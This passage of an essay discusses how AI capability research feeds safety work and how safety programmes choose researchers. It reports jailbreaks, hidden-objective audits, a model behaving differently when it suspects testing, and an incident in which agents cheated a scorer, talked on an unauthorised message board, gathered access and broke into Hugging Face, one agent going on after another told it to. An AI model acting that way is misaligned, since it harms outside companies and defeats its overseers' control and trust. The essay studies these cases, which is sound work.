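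The research became more immediately useful when chatbots arrived. In 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and elsewhere showed that software could find strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Ren and colleagues describe this attack as a direct counterpart of the attack on pictures. Methods of getting round a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks. They matter for catastrophic risk because a jailbroken chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon.

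Companies now defend their models with separate classifiers that screen requests and answers. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its classifiers had cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban a user who keeps trying, so the calculation only illustrates why a low success rate per attempt isn't enough.

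Researchers, as well as papers, brought this knowledge to work on catastrophic risk. Aleksander Madry, whose group at MIT made the repeated attack on pictures a standard test, went on to lead OpenAI's work on preparing for catastrophic risks. Zico Kolter, who had studied how to prove that a classifier resists such attacks, helped develop the gibberish attack and later chaired OpenAI's safety committee.

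Of the three lines of work, this one has most clearly helped against catastrophic risk, at least the risk of misuse by people. It helps less against a model with hidden goals. Developers can train a model to resist every attack they can produce, but Hubinger worries about a model that acts on its hidden goals only when it receives a signal they can't produce.

### Looking inside the model

Academic interpretability research began largely with the question of whether a person should trust a prediction. In 2016, researchers at the University of Washington introduced LIME, which explains a classifier's answer by hiding parts of the input and measuring how the answer changes. To test it, the researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME highlighted the snow, and people were much less likely to trust the classifier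 after seeing the explanations.

This kind of explanation can help a doctor tell whether a diagnosis depends on the tumour or on a label in the corner of the scan. It shows which parts of the input mattered, but much less about what the model did with them. Someone who suspects a model of hiding a goal needs to know how it got from input to output, which is why safety researchers put so much effort into studying internal mechanisms.

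Interpretability researchers have borrowed from outside the field. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity inside a network into thousands of simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at any time. The idea goes back to neuroscientists in the 1990s, who used it to explain how the brain might represent what the eyes see. Anthropic and others have used it to find patterns in language models that correspond to particular places, people or kinds of mistake.

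The tool has had some success in audits. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability alone helped.

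Later that year, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspecting that it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in certain tests. Such a tool would be very useful to Mina, who has to wonder whether a model thinks it is unobserved. LIME couldn't have done this, since it only explains individual answers.

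But auditors also rely on a much simpler method, reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. Google researchers popularised this written reasoning in 2022 because it made language models better at tasks such as arithmetic, and AI companies have since trained models to do much more of it. Monitoring software can check it for signs of cheating. Work meant to make AI more capable therefore gave safety teams one of their best sources of evidence, though that evidence will stay useful only while models keep writing down what they are really doing.

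### Safety scores that rise by themselves

If making AI more capable can also help with safety, a good score on a safety test may not reflect any safety research. Ren and colleagues set out to measure how often this happens. Several of them, including Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which is concerned about catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to belittle the field.

They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. From these they calculated one capability score for each model, using the combination of tests on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same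 order, 0% means no overall relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

They reversed some of the scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. The table gives a selection of their results.

| What the test covers | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long texts, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
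| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Stating confidence accurately | Calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting the gibberish attack | GCG | −28.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

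Tests of general capability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four safety tests in the table tracked capability at least as closely as capability tests usually track each other. A company could improve its results on these safety tests just by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and think around half of the safety tests they examined were open to it. They blame public relations, researchers who want safety grants, and a habit of treating anything from a well-known safety team as safety research.

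A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on answers it gives with 70% confidence. How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend heavily on how calibration is measured. The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, because it also rewards a model for answering more questions correctly. An alternative that leaves this out had a correlation of 20.1%.

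Robustness tests also differed in how closely they tracked ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks had helped create ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult. Scores on it had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while the correlation for robustness to an attack that changes pixels step by step was −41.8%. Researchers who spent years on natural photographs were probably working on something that better classifiers would have achieved anyway.

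The researchers' motives were a poor guide to which tests measured something separate from capability. Ren and colleagues note that scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, had caught on with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but with few other researchers. The two datasets they examined from that area were among the closest to pure tests of capability, unlike the main tests of bias, a typical concern of people who study present harms.

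This criticism is a little unfair to research on oversight. Researchers can use the hard questions in such datasets to compare methods of supervision, and they can test every method on the same model so that differences between models don't affect the result. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to forget to do this once a test becomes popular. Their criticism is convincing for scores in product announcements, but much less so for careful experiments that use the same questions.

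A high correlation with capability also doesn't make a property unimportant. A model has to understand ethics before it can behave ethically, so it's good if bigger models understand it better. Bigger models' behaviour was less encouraging, because they were more likely to agree with whatever the user said. A test can also have a low correlation with capability and still measure nothing useful. These results come from models of 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues advise repeating the measurements as training methods change.

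The study still gives a useful rule for judging accidental help, which is to ask what would have happened without it. Leech counted some capabilities research as a contribution to safety. Ren and colleagues would object that companies will do that research anyway, and that it also produces models with more knowledge of weapons.

### Critch's ranking

Andrew Critch applied a similar rule in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) and reached very different priorities. He rated existing fields by how much they would help to prevent an existential catastrophe, and separately by how much a newcomer would learn from them. He gave research on unfamiliar inputs, the kind Ruth does, a low rating for direct help, and described contributions to alignment as generally unhelpful too. He thought much more highly of computational social choice, the study of how to combine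 many people's preferences into one decision, for example by voting.

Critch objected that robustness research can bring forward the release of AI systems without making them more reliable at release. Suppose companies won't release an AI agent until it makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. If robustness research gets them there a year early, they release the agent a year sooner with the same error rate, and everyone else has a year less to prepare. Christiano replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better robustness research should also make the released system more reliable. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that it is roughly correct to ignore the other qualities.

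Even so, he wanted people to learn about robustness, because it might help answer a question he considered vital. If an operation was safe the first 1,000 times in a controlled setting, how can anyone know it will be safe a million times in a changing world? Mina has this problem with her 1,000 unwatched tasks. Christiano found it odd to consider the question vital but place so little value on the field that studies it.

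Christiano and Critch disagreed about alignment because they feared different things. Christiano argued that if developers can control what AI systems are trying to do, fewer systems will do things nobody wants. Critch assigned the largest share of his probability of disaster to other causes. He thought giving everyone a loyal and powerful AI could make society so fast and complicated that people would lose track of it. In his view, AI systems also need to fit into society by being open about what they do and visibly fair.

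Researchers on fairness and accountability would recognise these aims. Critch also praised the European Union's data protection law because it led governments to start deciding what companies may design their systems to do. Daniel Filan, the podcast host, objected that many demands for accountability, such as rules that protect established companies from new competitors, are unjust or useless.

Critch's list shows that estimates of how much work done for other reasons helps against catastrophic risk depend heavily on the threat one has in mind. Someone who fears jailbreaks will value research on attacks against image classifiers, while someone who fears a society nobody can understand may get more from voting theory. Ren and colleagues would want measurements, but no benchmark can settle which disaster is more likely. All of them would agree that it matters which problems industry will solve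 without outside help, a question Critch discussed in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

### What the July 2026 attack revealed

The attack on Hugging Face gave industry a strong reason to solve some of the problems that had worried the pessimists. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to four habits of the agents: cheating to get rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they weren't supposed to have.

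In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. According to OpenAI, many of them already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found it. The intrusion into another company did not improve their scores.

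Software that breaks into other companies is a legal and commercial disaster, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report says the company judged it as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's remedies include better isolation, more monitoring, and rewards for agents that stop and report a broken task. Anton, who thinks the risk argument fails, could work on any of these remedies.

Some agents in the incident also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, which the risk argument predicts. It only partly answers Thorstad, who doubts that AI systems will seek power regardless of the consequences, because some agents refused to take part in the attack, which they considered wrong. Another hesitated, then carried on after a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

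OpenAI's staff discovered the attack through ordinary computer security, when an alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials led them to the agents. The company had built software to monitor its models' written reasoning but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved the software with hindsight. The company also hadn't applied the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, which it found could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

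Some of the transfer had already happened, but OpenAI failed to use it. Critch and Christiano had argued about when companies release AI systems, but the model behind most of the attack was for internal use only.

The company also missed a warning. A team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't realise what this meant. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. Someone who understood the risk argument, even without believing that AI will probably kill everyone, might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were leaving each other messages.

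People who worry about catastrophe supplied much of the outside scrutiny. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only activity from 7 to 13 July, although the agents' first known message dates from May.

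METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would need to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see which parts led to the behaviour. This would be slow and expensive, and a company that mainly wants the attacks to stop has less reason to pay for it.

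People with either motive now work on many of the same problems, but they would stop at different points. Suppose OpenAI's new training reduces unauthorised actions from one in 1,000 tasks to one in a million. Someone responsible for the product might reasonably move on, but someone worried about catastrophe would ask what happened in the remaining cases, and whether the training had removed the agents' tendency to cheat or taught them to cheat only where monitors wouldn't notice.

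They also differ about how much warning to expect. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

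## Whether employers and training programmes should select for belief

People who fear a catastrophe now work on many of the same problems as people who don't, so an organisation hiring safety researchers can expect applications from both. It could ask applicants what they believe or how their work would reduce the risk, or it could look only at their skills.

### What applicants have to show

MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, comes closest to asking for belief. According to its application guide, the programme's only goal is to reduce catastrophic AI risks. It looks for people who already know the field's "AI risk models" and are "genuinely committed" to alignment, security and governance, "not just a general career in AI". About 4–7% of applicants get in.

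MATS (2026) describes its ideal summer applicant as someone with research experience, "strong motivation" to make a career of AI safety, and an introductory course's worth of knowledge about the field. It also encourages people who don't meet every criterion to apply. The formal tests for the following winter's programme measure skill. Applicants take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and those who want to do experiments may also take a coding test of three to five hours. Applicants have to show their commitment in written answers, references and interviews.

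The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for four months, and over a third of past fellows have gone on to work for Anthropic. An earlier advertisement listed being "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" first among the signs of a good fit. In its call for the next January cohort, Anthropic stresses research ability and tells applicants they don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience.

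The Future of Life Institute's rules for its *Technical PhD Fellowships* require the research itself to bear on existential risk. Preventing collisions between self-driving cars doesn't automatically qualify, but it can as part of a "coherent plan" for applying the results to existential risk. Ruth's detector for unfamiliar sounds might therefore qualify, though she would have to understand the risk argument to write the plan. Stephen Casper, who urged safety researchers to work more on present harms, held one of these fellowships.

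Fellows also promise to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build AGI and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. This promise is a much costlier sign of commitment than a sentence in a cover letter, but it tests an opinion about companies rather than belief in the risk argument. Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike, for example, are convinced of the danger and work at Anthropic. The institute isn't taking applications this autumn while it reconsiders the programme.

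The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a different approach with the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in 2025. The five criteria in its *How to apply* cover the proposal's relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and the team's ability to deliver it. Applicants have to outline "pathways for impact", but none of the criteria concerns their beliefs or motives. *Our priority research areas* sorts the fund's research questions by academic discipline, and the institute invited proposals from anyone who saw a connection with their own work.

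UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff helped 101 shortlisted teams to "sharpen their theory of change", meaning their account of how the work would lead to safer AI. The 60 winning projects include one by economists who study rules and incentives and another by Stanford researchers who want to make AI training outcomes more predictable. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

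| Programme | What it asks about motives | What it asks about reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | "Genuinely committed" | Familiarity with "AI risk models" |
| Anthropic Fellows | "Motivated by reducing catastrophic risks" (earlier advertisement) | Little, since mentors propose the projects |
| Future of Life Institute | A promise about future pay | Research that bears on existential risk |
| Alignment Project | Nothing | "Pathways for impact" |

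The criteria that concern the applicant's state of mind are about motivation rather than belief. Tunde, who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand but works on it because so much is at stake, could honestly claim to be motivated by reducing the risk. Carla thinks catastrophe is likely, but she could not make that claim because she took her job for the salary. Mina's curiosity might count as strong motivation for a career in safety research, but it wouldn't fit the wording of Anthropic's earlier advertisement.

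Commitment is also partly a substitute for a track record. The Alignment Project could ignore applicants' motives because it had other evidence to judge them by. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) warned career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. A programme for beginners has much less of that evidence, so it has more reason to ask applicants why they want to join.

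### Why an employer might want believers

An employer has the most to gain from selecting believers when it gives researchers a lot of freedom. About three-quarters of MATS fellows stay on for six to twelve months after the first 12 weeks, and the programme expects them to work largely on their own. They make many small choices that no mentor sees, such as whether to spend a week on an odd result that doesn't fit the paper. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to spend the week. But she can't tell which odd results matter just by believing the argument, and Joel, who believes it but can't connect it to his project, would need as much supervision as anyone.

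Believers may also be more likely to stay in AI safety when other work pays better. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. MATS reported in January 2026 that about 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. Suppose, for illustration, that only 60% would have stayed in the field if the programme had ignored commitment. A less committed applicant would then have to be a third more productive to have the same expected contribution. Some doubters would be, because researchers differ widely in skill. Nobody knows the real figure, because MATS has no comparison group.

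The most uncomfortable argument for selecting believers is about trust. In 2025, three people left Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. This started a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly in *casebash's Shortform*. Critics thought safety researchers could collaborate with less worried people only if those people didn't use what they learned to speed up AI. A defender of the company's work replied that faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits sooner, without predictably causing long-term harms large enough to outweigh them.

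A person with that view might understand the risk argument very well, so Epoch wouldn't have detected the view by testing for understanding, though it might have by asking about belief. But an Epoch employee objected that a field that took its forecasts only from committed advocates would become an intellectual bubble. Believers can speed up AI too. People who feared a catastrophe helped found OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

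### What the question would cost

Applicants can easily claim to believe the risk argument, particularly when a programme publishes advice on how to get in. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme that admits only believers. Of these, 400 believe the argument and say so, 400 don't and admit it, and 200 don't but claim they do. The programme rejects the 400 who admit they don't believe and keeps the 200 who lie, so the share of honest applicants falls from 80% to 67%. This is bad for a field whose members may have to report embarrassing findings about their own employer's models.

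An employer can also end up with a team of believers without asking anyone what they believe. MATS told applicants in 2025 that strong references from known researchers were a significant sign of fit. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows. Checking a stranger does take time, but many people in AI safety live together, date each other and use the same online forums, so an employer who hires acquaintances will often hire people with similar opinions.

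A belief requirement would also put off some skilled doubters. In the Transformer article, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares academics' old suspicion of the field to people's wariness of a religious recruiter. Asking job applicants whether they believe the risk arguments would seem to justify that suspicion. The Alignment Project attracted hundreds of research teams without asking this, though nobody can tell how many of them the question would have deterred.

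Doubters who stay away from the field might have caught mistakes. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the errors of scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. The scheming studies mostly come from a small, overlapping group who already expect very powerful AI soon, which may make them too ready to interpret ambiguous behaviour as scheming. The critics take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it. Even the attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle how researchers should interpret a model's behaviour in an artificial test.

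An example with invented figures shows how much a doubter could add. Four colleagues check an experiment that seems to show a model scheming. Each has a 30% chance of spotting a serious flaw if she expected the result, and a 60% chance if it surprises her. Four believers, who expect the result, will all miss the flaw 24% of the time. Replacing one of them with a doubter lowers this to 14%. If the experiment instead seems to show that a model is safe, a group of four doubters would benefit just as much from replacing one member with a believer. The calculation assumes that the four checks are independent, which is less likely if the colleagues read the same forums.

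One reader of the Transformer article called for more balance, commenting that most MATS scholars publish at a main academic conference and that the people behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, have worked closely with researchers who regard AI as a normal technology. If so, the field is less closed than its social life suggests. The article's own example of a research fashion is also about method. Dan Hendrycks blames the popularity of one kind of interpretability on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. A team could admit several people who doubt the risk argument, and all of them might still want to use the same fashionable tool.

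### Ahmed's study of the field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) study how such a community forms, analysing four of its activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their introduction imagines a computer science student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. Each step is reasonable, but by the time she knows enough to judge the risk argument properly, she may owe her friends and her career to people who accept it.

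Ahmed and her co-authors argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They think outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims, because it fuses moral convictions with claims about the world. De (2026) draws on their work to study how AI companies talk about safety.

Their study gives employers a reason to worry about selecting for belief, because a club, a career adviser and a hiring manager may each favour people who have already passed through the others. But they set out to describe the community rather than compare the research of believers and doubters. A close community can also be right. Early supporters of the germ theory of disease presumably had many friends in common, and their theory proved correct.

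The study has drawn few detailed replies from inside the field. On LessWrong, one reader of the abstract and introduction complained that they could not find the main takeaway. Other research suggests that the community is less united than Ahmed and her co-authors imply. The experts McLean interviewed disagreed even about the story of a takeover by misaligned AI. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on AI safety with their work on tropical diseases and cultured meat, and found "various and contested" ambitions.

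Ahmed has since put her criticism more strongly. According to the hosts of the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community sustains its own sense of urgency, much of which comes from American hostility to China. This may describe some people who want to win a race to AGI, but it doesn't describe Yoshua Bengio, who began to worry when he saw what ChatGPT could do.

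### Testing understanding instead

An employer could ask questions that believers and doubters can answer equally well. Suppose an applicant wants to build software that reads an AI model's written reasoning and flags signs of cheating. An interviewer could ask her to:

- state the risk argument, and say which step her project addresses;
- name the step she thinks is weakest, and say what evidence would strengthen it;
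- describe a result that would make her project useless.

Joel might answer the last question by saying that the software could be too slow. Mina would see that the project depends on the model writing down what it is doing. She would give the model the same tasks with its written reasoning switched off. If it cheated just as successfully, she would conclude that it could probably cheat without leaving a trace for her software to find.

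The question of which step is weakest has no single right answer. Thorstad would choose the step about power, and Barak might say that people will see the danger in time to correct it. The interviewer should mark the candidate's reasons, and a believer who can't find any weakness should score as low as a sceptic who can't state the argument.

MATS already uses something like this test after admission. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, scholars in 2025 had to write a research plan about a month into the programme, setting out their threat model and theory of change. Later decisions about who receives more funding depend partly on a double-blind review of the fellows' work, so reviewers can't simply reward fellows for their connections.

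Testing people after they arrive makes sense because they can learn. In 2023, MATS taught scholars to identify a threat model and reason back from it to a research problem. MATS reported that scholars in the following winter's programme rated their own ability to construct a theory of change 1.25 points higher out of 10. The gain is modest, and people are poor judges of their own progress. Still, a programme can reasonably admit a gifted physicist who knows little about the risk argument and promise to explain it to her. Saphra's comparison with religion would be fair if the programme promised to make her believe the argument.

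Applicants can rehearse for the interview, and once everyone knows the questions, introductory courses will teach good answers to them. The questions also favour people who talk well. Interviewers can't use them to judge whether somebody will persist through two years of disappointing results, or what she'll do with her knowledge if she leaves. Nor can they use them to identify the person Yudkowsky is looking for, who notices dangers that nobody has listed.

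Interviewers have biases too, and may give higher marks to applicants who doubt the same step in the risk argument as they do. An employer could reduce this by having two people mark the answers separately, one who accepts the argument and one who doesn't. To judge persistence, an employer would do better to look at past work or set a longer task. Neel Nanda, for example, has asked applicants to his MATS stream to do about 12 hours of research.

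### Leaders, researchers and engineers

The right test also depends on the job. Someone who chooses the problems for a team of ten over three years is directing thirty person-years of work, and her mistakes may not show until the end. She needs to understand the risk argument better than anyone she hires. Belief also matters most in this job, because her estimate of the risk can change which problem looks best. If the organisation wants her to plan for a 30% chance of catastrophe but she privately puts it at 1%, it should find out before appointing her. A funder supporting several teams can accept a wider range of views, and might deliberately choose leaders who disagree.

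Someone working on a defined project has fewer chances to go wrong in this way. Anthropic's mentors suggest projects to fellows, who choose one and help shape it. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, a stream that tests models for misalignment, also offers predefined directions. It asks for "interest in mitigating misalignment and loss-of-control risk", which Mina has. It also mentions understanding why alignment is difficult to evaluate. That understanding is more useful than belief here, since the researcher has to notice when a test result is falsely reassuring.

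An engineer who keeps the test computers running can do most of the job without understanding the risk argument. But the OpenAI staff who restarted the tests shortly before the Hugging Face attack had missed a warning sign. It might have helped to spend an hour explaining to them what the tests were for and whom to call if the agents did anything strange. If an engineer has access to a dangerous model, her employer should care far more about her honesty and discretion than about her estimate of the chance of extinction.
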